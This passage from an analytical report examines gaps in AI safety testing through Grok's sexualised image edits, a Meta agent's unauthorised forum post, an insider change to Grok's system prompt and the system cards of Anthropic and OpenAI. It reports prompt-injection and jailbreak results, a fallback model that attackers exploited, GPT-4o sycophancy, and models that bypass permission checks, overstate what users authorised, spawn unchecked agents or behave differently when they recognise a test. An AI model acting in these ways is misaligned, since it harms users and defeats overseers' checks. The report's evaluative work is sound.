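The first two estimates cover the same 11 days but differ by more than a million. The Commissioner took no position on the volume and found only that such images were present, which the companies did not deny. "Minimal attire" is broader than non-consensual sexual imagery. Computer Weekly reports that 81% of the people in AI Forensics' minimal-attire images appeared to be women. X Corp.'s 126 removals can't be used to estimate the total, because they depended on someone in Canada seeing and reporting a post.

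#### Findings and open investigations

In June 2026 the Commissioner found that both companies had broken Canadian law. They had no valid consent from the people pictured, and had launched the image tool without properly assessing the risks or building robust safeguards. The companies disagreed, arguing that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate and that the companies were taking all reasonable steps to prevent abuse. They refused to suspend the image tool but agreed to outside audits and quarterly reports. The Commissioner cannot issue orders under the current law (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026).

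Ofcom, the British regulator, still had its case open on 14 October and had narrowed it to X's duties concerning illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The European Commission is also investigating. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) points out that EU law requires large platforms to assess their own risks, and that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread as low risk.

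#### A bystander whom the text tests left out

Five weeks before the "Edit Image" button appeared, xAI published test results for its latest language model in the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). With a jailbreak added, the model answered at most 2% of a set of single-turn requests that violate the company's policy. The table of malicious-use results also covers harmful agent tasks and prompt injection, but it has no row for editing photographs of real people. A different model, Grok Imagine, handled the images.

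The assumptions here are that the medium is text and that the request itself reveals the harm. When the request concerns a photograph, the harm depends largely on whether the person pictured has consented, which neither the words nor the image can prove. It also depends on who sees the result. The Commissioner criticised xAI for not assessing the @Grok account separately, since its replies are public by default. xAI saw no need because it considered @Grok only another way to reach existing functions. That answer leaves out how many people can see an image in a public thread, though it would be reasonable if only the model's output mattered.

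xAI had not forgotten the bystander altogether. Its privacy assessment acknowledged that someone could use Grok to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. One of the precautions it cited was a limit on queries from people who had not logged in, to make abusers easier to trace and ban. It rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. In terms of expected harm, xAI had identified the attacker and the victim but badly underestimated the number of attempts, which a new button could multiply overnight.

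#### Warnings before the launch

A test that included bystanders would have been easy to run. *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* (Gairola, 2026) describes how nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves or colleagues to Grok in early 2026, after X had restricted the public version. In private use, Grok still produced sexualised images, even after the reporters told it that the subjects had not consented. A lack of information about consent therefore cannot fully explain why Grok produced them.

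The failure seems to have been common before the launch too. For the *Washington Post* article *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. One person who worked with the image generator had often seen requests to "undress" someone since spring 2025 and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. If that is right, a test of just three such requests would have had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the problem.

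Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Some of the former employees spoke anonymously, and neither X nor xAI responded in detail. Some warnings also came from outside the companies. Lawfare traces non-consensual sexual imagery from Grok back to August 2024, and a public complaint in June 2025 received more than 27 million views. The reporting also suggests that the companies had little capacity to act on warnings. xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and staff at X struggled to work out which xAI team to contact.

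On this evidence, the main failure was launching despite warnings. A formal test might have helped if a bad result had automatically blocked the release. Otherwise, management would probably have launched anyway. Vergnolle similarly asks whether Europe needs new rules or should enforce the ones it has, with an EU ban on "nudification" tools taking effect in December 2026.

xAI and X Corp. blame adversarial users who circumvented their safeguards. Users did circumvent them, but the filters included checks for particular key words, such as "child", and disguised wording is one of the first things an adversarial tester tries.

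The episode also counts against the view that developers can test narrowly and fix the rest after release. The companies began investigating on 28 December but did not block such requests to @Grok until 8 January, or to the other versions until 14 January. Nearly all of the estimated 3 million images were therefore made when the companies already knew about the problem. X Corp. later reported that its measures had cut violations by about half, but did not say from what total.

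### An agent that posted on Meta's internal forum

In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta contributed to an internal data leak. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that an engineer used the agent to analyse a technical question an employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer on the forum without authorisation. An employee then followed its advice, and for nearly two hours staff without the proper authorisation could access systems containing sensitive company and user data.

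Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. The company confirmed the leak to The Guardian (2026) but said that nobody had mishandled user data. It also said that a human could have given the same bad advice.

Accounts differ over how much to blame the agent. The automatically generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) attributes the exposure to a rogue agent that gave inaccurate advice and acted without approval. Particle.news' *Meta Marks AI Agent Mishap as Sev 1* paraphrases Meta's spokesperson as saying that the agent took no technical action beyond posting, and that the changes people made afterwards caused the exposure. Both accounts fit the events, in which the agent did something it wasn't allowed to do and a person who could change access settings trusted what it wrote.

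Meta was both the deployer and the main victim here. None of the reports describes a hostile message or a harmful request, so tests based on either would have given the engineer no warning. By March 2026 researchers did have tests, including OpenAgentSafety, for agents that misbehave during harmless tasks. Zhang and Jiang's later list of harms to the deployer has a category for actions beyond what the owner authorised.

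Testing for the unauthorised post would be simple. An evaluator could give the agent a copy of the forum, ask it to analyse a question, and use a program rather than a judge to check for new posts. If agents did this fairly often, a few dozen trials would show it. There had also been a recent warning about this kind of failure. In the February account that Li and colleagues cite, an agent deleted a user's inbox despite an instruction to confirm before acting.

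It is much less certain that such a test would have prevented the leak. Requiring the agent to get the engineer's approval before posting would have helped only if the engineer had spotted the mistake in the draft. Otherwise, the same wrong advice would have gone on the forum with a human's endorsement, and the employee might have trusted it even more.

To cover the rest of the chain, testers would need to measure how often the agent's technical advice is dangerous and how often employees follow it. Most agent tests score what the agent does through its tools, so dangerous advice doesn't affect the score until somebody acts on it. Meta could instead have studied staff who received a mixture of sound and unsound answers in an isolated copy of its systems. That would cost more than checking a simulated forum, but it would test Meta's claim that the agent was no worse than a human colleague.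 An agent as accurate as a human colleague can still do more harm if it answers many more questions or if people check its answers less carefully.

Public accounts don't show whether Meta had run either kind of test, or whether anyone had warned against giving the agent access to the forum. A broader test would plausibly have caught the unauthorised post, but it is unknown whether it would have prevented the exposure. Meta could also have blocked the agent from posting any message until someone approved it, which would have stopped the unauthorised post without anyone having to predict it.

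### The May 2025 change to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025 the @Grok account began inserting comments about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said publicly the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the account's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. According to xAI, the change added an instruction to give a particular response on a political topic, which violated its policies, and the person had bypassed its normal review process.

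xAI did not name the person or give a motive, and outsiders could not check the account. If someone senior had approved the change, the case would be about a deployer's policy and not about an insider. Taken at face value, it shows how much power a single insider can have. A stranger who plants an instruction in an email has to hope that the assistant reads and obeys it. An administrator's instruction reaches every conversation, and the model's training tells it to obey.

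Jailbreak tests usually assume that the attacker can't change the standing instructions, and the MLCommons benchmark still does. It is hard to establish what xAI tested internally in May 2025. Two months later it released Grok 4 without a safety report, and Nolan (2025) found that the company claimed to have run internal evaluations but gave no details.

xAI published results that August, in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). It tested the model with the company's refusal policy written into the system prompt, which suggests another danger from insiders: anyone who can edit the prompt can delete a policy stored there. By November, xAI was also reporting results for a "System Jailbreak", apparently an attack placed in the standing instructions. Grok 4.1 answered 2% of harmful requests or fewer under this attack. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) puts the rate at zero, in a set of tests that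 still focused on catastrophic risk.

Those results are weak evidence about a repeat of the May incident, because they measure whether hostile instructions make Grok answer harmful requests from users. In May, people were asking about ordinary subjects, and the harm was the unrequested political content in the replies. A test could cover this by adding a political instruction to the prompt and asking innocent questions. But it would probably show that Grok follows its standing instructions, which is what deployers normally want. The model can't distinguish an authorised instruction from an unauthorised one with the same wording, much as the email assistant can't determine from the words alone who wants the invoices forwarded.

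Testing the company's procedures would have been more useful. A trusted employee could have tried to put a harmless change into the live prompt without a second person's approval. xAI says someone bypassed its review, so this test would probably have exposed the weakness. Lax procedures were also the main weakness in Anderson's cash-machine cases.

An automatic check after every change would also have helped catch an insertion this conspicuous. If a quarter of replies contained the political material, asking ten ordinary questions would reveal it about 94% of the time. A subtler insider could escape the check by changing answers on only one topic.

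xAI had already received a warning of that kind. In February 2025, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking. By May, then, the company knew that one person could alter what Grok told the public. Its public statements don't show whether it tightened the review in between, so the May incident could reflect either inaction after a warning or a repair that did not work.

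After the second incident, xAI promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, set up round-the-clock monitoring, and publish Grok's system prompts. Outsiders can check the published prompts for suspicious instructions, but they still have to trust that the live system uses the same text.

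## What developers' release documents test

When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's safety tests and their results. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark leaves out closed models, and for these the system card may be the most detailed evidence a buyer can get. The best cards cover more parties than almost any published benchmark.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September runs to more than 200 pages and describes one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields and is available only to vetted users. Version 5.2 followed on 9 November with the same division, which Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The November card keeps most of the September card's main headings,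 judging by the blogger Mowshowitz's section-by-section review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Which parties Anthropic tests for

The table shows what the September card covers for each party to an AI system. Where the table gives two percentages, the first is for the model through the API and the second is for Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product.

| Party | What Anthropic tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
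| User who asks for harm in one message | Requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages | 94.67% and 99.53% harmless replies |
| User who steers a conversation towards harm | Conversations with a simulated user, here on child safety | 84% and 100% handled appropriately |
| User at risk | Conversations about suicide and self-harm | 60% and 94% handled appropriately |
| User at risk | Conversations about disordered eating | Experts' impressions, no figure |
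| Third party | Instructions hidden in material that an agent reads | 0.07% to 56.87% of attempts succeeded, depending on the test |
| Bystander | Requests for help in building systems that make sexual images without consent | "Comparably" to the previous model, no figure |
| Deployer | Standing instructions that tell the model to assert falsehoods | It complied more often than recent Claude models when it judged the harm to be low |
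| The model itself | Monitoring of its use inside Anthropic | It worked around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of completions |
| Software supplier, or an insider at the deployer or developer | No section of its own | None |

The company with the email assistant would build on the API and write its own standing instructions, so the lower percentages apply to it. For single harmful messages, the failure rate is about eleven times as high through the API as on Claude.ai, where Anthropic's standing instructions include safety rules. Some of these failures are mild. In one, the model refused to name a drug dose but explained how to make an injection safer, and Anthropic, which made its grading deliberately strict, counted the reply as harmful.

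Test results for single messages and whole conversations differ most for users at risk. Through the API, 99.3% of the model's single replies about suicide and self-harm were harmless, but it handled only 60% of whole conversations appropriately. A conversation passes only if the model behaves well throughout, so the two tests aren't equivalent.

The 60% figure has a margin of error of 14 points. If that is a 95% interval, Anthropic graded only about 50 conversations, which is enough to reveal a common weakness but not a rare one. Experts who read the transcripts for other topics noticed that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

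Language coverage is also narrower than it looks. The seven languages are Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, and Anthropic combines their results into one rate, so a bad result in one language could go unnoticed. The seven include none of the African languages in which Abdullahi and colleagues found that safety filters performed badly.

The two rows without a figure concern people who appear in the past year's lawsuits and investigations. On sexual images, Anthropic writes that "a small number of responses" gave some technical help under limited conditions, which is too vague to use in calculating expected harm. Claude produces only text, so it can't alter a photograph as Grok did for its users, but it could help someone write software that does.

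OpenAI describes the safety of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, mainly by comparison with its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its public overview, Astra responds more safely to difficult requests taken from real use and from human red-teamers, including cases where the danger comes from the context rather than an explicit request, and applies limits for users under 18 more consistently. These are useful things to test, but a buyer can't work out Astra's failure rate from these comparisons alone.

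An earlier comparison by the technology news site VentureBeat, from when GPT-5.2 was current, found that of three leading developers, only Anthropic published how the success rate of prompt injection grows over repeated attempts, or how much safeguards reduce it. All three had used outside testers, so the difference was in what they published.

### Hidden instructions and an older model

Anthropic measured third-party attacks on Fable 5.1 in several ways, and the results differ by a factor of several hundred. The extra safeguards in the table are programs that check incoming material for planted instructions and, in the browser test, also block risky actions.

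| Test | Successful attempts, no extra safeguards | Successful attempts, extra safeguards | Scenarios broken despite extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's collection of 1,804 existing attacks | 0.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Computer use, attacker that adapts | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser, attacks developed on an older model | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Coding, attacker that adapts | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
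| Coding, stronger attacker that adapts | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

The collection in the first row comes from public competitions like those Dziemian and colleagues studied. An attacker who makes 15 attempts succeeds 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 9.2% against the strongest model from another developer. The comparison is uneven because Gray Swan tests the other developers' models through their public services, which may or may not include extra safeguards.

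The test also changes between releases. In July, The Decoder reported a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. In September, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the same model's rate was 4.8%. A buyer who compared Fable 5.1's 1.0% with the July figure would think the risk had halved, but the rate on the same test fell by nearly four fifths.

When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter detects a risky request, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. In both coding tests, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

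So a safeguard against malicious users apparently made the product easier for third parties to hijack. The evidence isn't conclusive. The filter doesn't choose requests at random, so the ones it sent to Opus 4.8 may have been the most dangerous. Gray Swan had also trained its attacking program on earlier Claude models, which may have made Opus 4.8 an easier target. On the collection of existing attacks, the fallback made no difference. Still, a tester who checked the filter only against malicious users, or who tested Fable 5.1 without it, could not have found the problem.

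Anthropic calls the adaptive tests "deliberately permissive" because the attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up, and repeated attempts may expose them, which is a fair reason not to treat 56.87% as a forecast. But Anthropic also notes that one hostile email can go to a thousand inboxes. Even at a 0.1% success rate per attempt, that mailing would succeed about once on average, without the sender trying any target twice.

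### The model's own conduct

The September card devotes far more space to the model as a possible source of harm than the published agent benchmarks do. Anthropic audits the model with simulated scenarios and monitors how its staff use it. In rare cases, Mythos 5.1 worked around broken permission checks or safety filters, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing its own goal, and judged that it was trying to finish the user's task.

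These incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At that rate, an organisation whose agents produce a million completions a day could see up to 100 incidents daily. Monitoring can also miss misconduct. Anthropic regards Mythos 5.1's skill at completing covert side tasks undetected as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Another difficulty is that the model can recognise a test. In the November card, Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, or even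 in which direction.

Test awareness could make the measured rate of misconduct much lower than the real one. Suppose Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly in those 43% of audits only because it thought it was being tested, and behaved normally in the rest. If it would otherwise misbehave equally often in both groups, its real rate of misconduct would be about 1.75 times the measured rate (1 ÷ 0.57). The ratio would be higher if the model mainly recognised the scenarios in which it was most likely to misbehave. Anthropic could estimate the ratio more precisely by rerunning the same audits with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed.

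Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution to the section on the model's conduct, writing that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The update also clarified which tests OpenAI had built after training, which matters because a model might have learned to pass a test that already existed during its training.

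### How a test result enters a decision

For most of these tests, no published number would automatically stop a release. The main exceptions are tests for catastrophic risks, for which developers set thresholds in advance. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the two for chemical and biological weapons describe different attackers.

A model crosses the lower threshold if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a known kind of weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one. Anthropic can keep a model available after it crosses a threshold, but must have protections in place, such as filters, restricted access and security against theft of the model's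 parameters.

#### Novices and experts

Testers estimate uplift, or how much more an attacker could achieve with the model than without it. Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios using a version of the model with its safeguards removed, and to rate its help from 0 to 4. Biologists gave a median of 2, the score for saving an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. With so few reviewers and such disagreement, the average is a poor guide to how much the model would help another specialist.

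In another exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three teams had general microbiologists and two had specialists in plant disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

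This suggests that the model closes much of the gap between generalists and specialists. It is weaker evidence of uplift, because all five teams used the model. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it, but a comparison group without the model would have been stronger evidence. The task was also defensive, and planning an attack may require different skills.

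Neither exercise directly tests the novice described in the lower threshold. In the red-teaming, however, the model made serious mistakes of scale and presented guesses as figures, and users who knew how to challenge it caught these errors more often than those who didn't. A novice may therefore get less help than the model's fluent answers suggest. Its high scores on automated tests, such as 0.58 on a test of virology knowledge where experts averaged 0.22, don't capture this.

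#### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold requires judgement. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls below the higher biological threshold, but he calls such assessments "a function of vibes" and asks what result would have crossed it. In a tabletop exercise for that model, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Without a cut-off set in advance, readers can't tell whether an estimate of 30 days would have changed the decision.

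Anthropic also treats uncertainty differently for different risks. It wasn't sure that its models had crossed the lower biological threshold, so it assumed that they had. On a test of running deceptive influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safeguards scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range for the higher of two risk tiers. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the scores were close to the test's maximum and the targets were simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but a test is of little use for the decision if even a nearly perfect score can't confirm that a model has crossed the threshold. The released version refused the task, so the risk comes mainly from someone who gets past its training to refuse.

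The dispute over automated AI research is sharper. In September, Anthropic said it had placed Mythos 5.1 below its threshold for this risk because it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress and the model was not close to replacing its researchers. Mowshowitz reports that a few days before the release of Mythos 5.2, the non-profit evaluator METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. He thinks Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed. The estimate is slightly below a doubling, but its range extends well above one, so whether the threshold counts as crossed depends on who has the burden of proof.

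Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A revision can correct a poorly set threshold, but it makes "below the threshold" findings from before and after the change harder to compare.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it was the first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top threshold in OpenAI's framework. A model at that level can find unknown weaknesses in several well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring. Whether that was enough depends on how well those protections work, so they need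 tests as demanding as those of the model's abilities.

External testers tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards by concealing their overall aim and splitting the work into harmless-looking requests. Six of ten sessions produced no working attack. The other four succeeded only with a second, weaker model, which supplied the critical steps. An attacker can combine several developers' models in this way, but each developer's thresholds apply only to its own models.

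### Attackers outside a security standard

In May 2025, Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 security standard, which is intended to prevent the theft of a model's parameters. The standard covered criminal groups and many other attackers but explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically target the company. Anthropic has since revised its policy, so its current exclusions may differ.

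Stating an exclusion like this shows readers what the rest of the safety case assumes. A thief with a copy of the parameters could run the model without Claude.ai's instructions, the cybersecurity filter or the programs that detect planted text, and could train away its refusals. Anthropic lists security against theft among its reasons for considering catastrophic biological risk low. That conclusion therefore depends on security against any attackers who could realistically reach the parameters, including those the standard doesn't cover.

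### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in 2025 shows what can happen when a developer sets no threshold for a type of failure and doesn't test for it. On 25 April the company released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. It began to withdraw the update three days later, and on 2 May it published an unusually candid account of the failure.

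The update had passed its tests. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release dealt largely with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, but no release test tracked it.

Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy itself. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive quantitative results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

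The user trial was misleading here, because a model that flatters people may well score higher when the trial measures whether they like it. Training had a similar flaw, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when the evidence is qualitative, and to add tests for sycophancy. The first promise matters more, because a new test covers one known failure, while letting uneasy testers delay a launch might also catch failures that nobody has named. But testers will sometimes feel uneasy about a harmless change, which could delay it unnecessarily.

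### Making exclusions visible

Several researchers want developers and benchmark designers to state their assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart argued in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that regulators should make developers list and justify each assumption behind their evaluations, including that they have considered every important threat. They argued that development should stop if a developer can't do so. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* asks benchmark designers to describe their blind spots. Li and colleagues propose a minimum standard for what agent benchmarks report.

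The strictest of these proposals would be hard to apply. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions, so a regulator who followed their rule would probably have to halt most advanced AI development. Some people would welcome that, but it is a much larger step than improving documentation. The milder proposals would take little effort and would help buyers who read the documentation.

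Buyers probably would not read such declarations. In its September card, Anthropic already identifies which form of the model it tested, explains why its adaptive attackers are stronger than real ones, and reports the weakness of its fallback model. But that weakness appears more than 80 pages in. The only prompt injection result in the executive summary is that Mythos 5.1 is Anthropic's most robust model so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. Someone who read only the summary would not learn that a stronger attacker broke 36 of 40 coding scenarios with the extra safeguards on.

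A short table at the front would help more than another chapter on limitations. It could have one row for each party, showing the worst relevant result and the product version it applies to, or "untested". A buyer could see in a minute that the card has no result for a malicious plug-in.

Developers might also declare a threat untested instead of testing for it. Writing that planted calendar entries are out of scope takes a minute, while building a realistic test of them may take weeks. Uplift trials are so demanding that Anthropic may omit them for models that don't advance the state of the art. A developer under pressure could end up with a long list of admitted gaps and no plan to close any of them. Attaching a consequence to each gap would reduce this risk. For example, if nobody has tested an assistant against hostile email, the supplier could ship it with email sending disabled.

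#### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators offer a partial check on what developers choose to test and disclose, but how much they can find depends on their access. Under an unpaid agreement, METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 using the API and some information from Anthropic, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR's observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and concern an early version of the model.

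METR's later assessment of AI research at Anthropic drew on much more internal information. Such access lets an evaluator examine how a company uses its models, which API tests can't show. It could also help answer questions that outsiders couldn't settle about OpenAI and xAI, such as whether safety staff had warned against a launch and whether anyone heeded the warning.

However, access does not widen the subject of an evaluation. METR's agreement for Mythos 5.2 covered the automation of AI research, so METR had no reason to check whether a stranger's email could make the model forward invoices. Outside testers also make mistakes. Gray Swan found that some results it had supplied for earlier Anthropic cards were labeled as coming from models without extended reasoning, when the models had in fact used it. Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to keep its blocking filters on, which makes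 their tests more like the product customers use but makes it harder to find out what the model would do if an attacker got past the filters.
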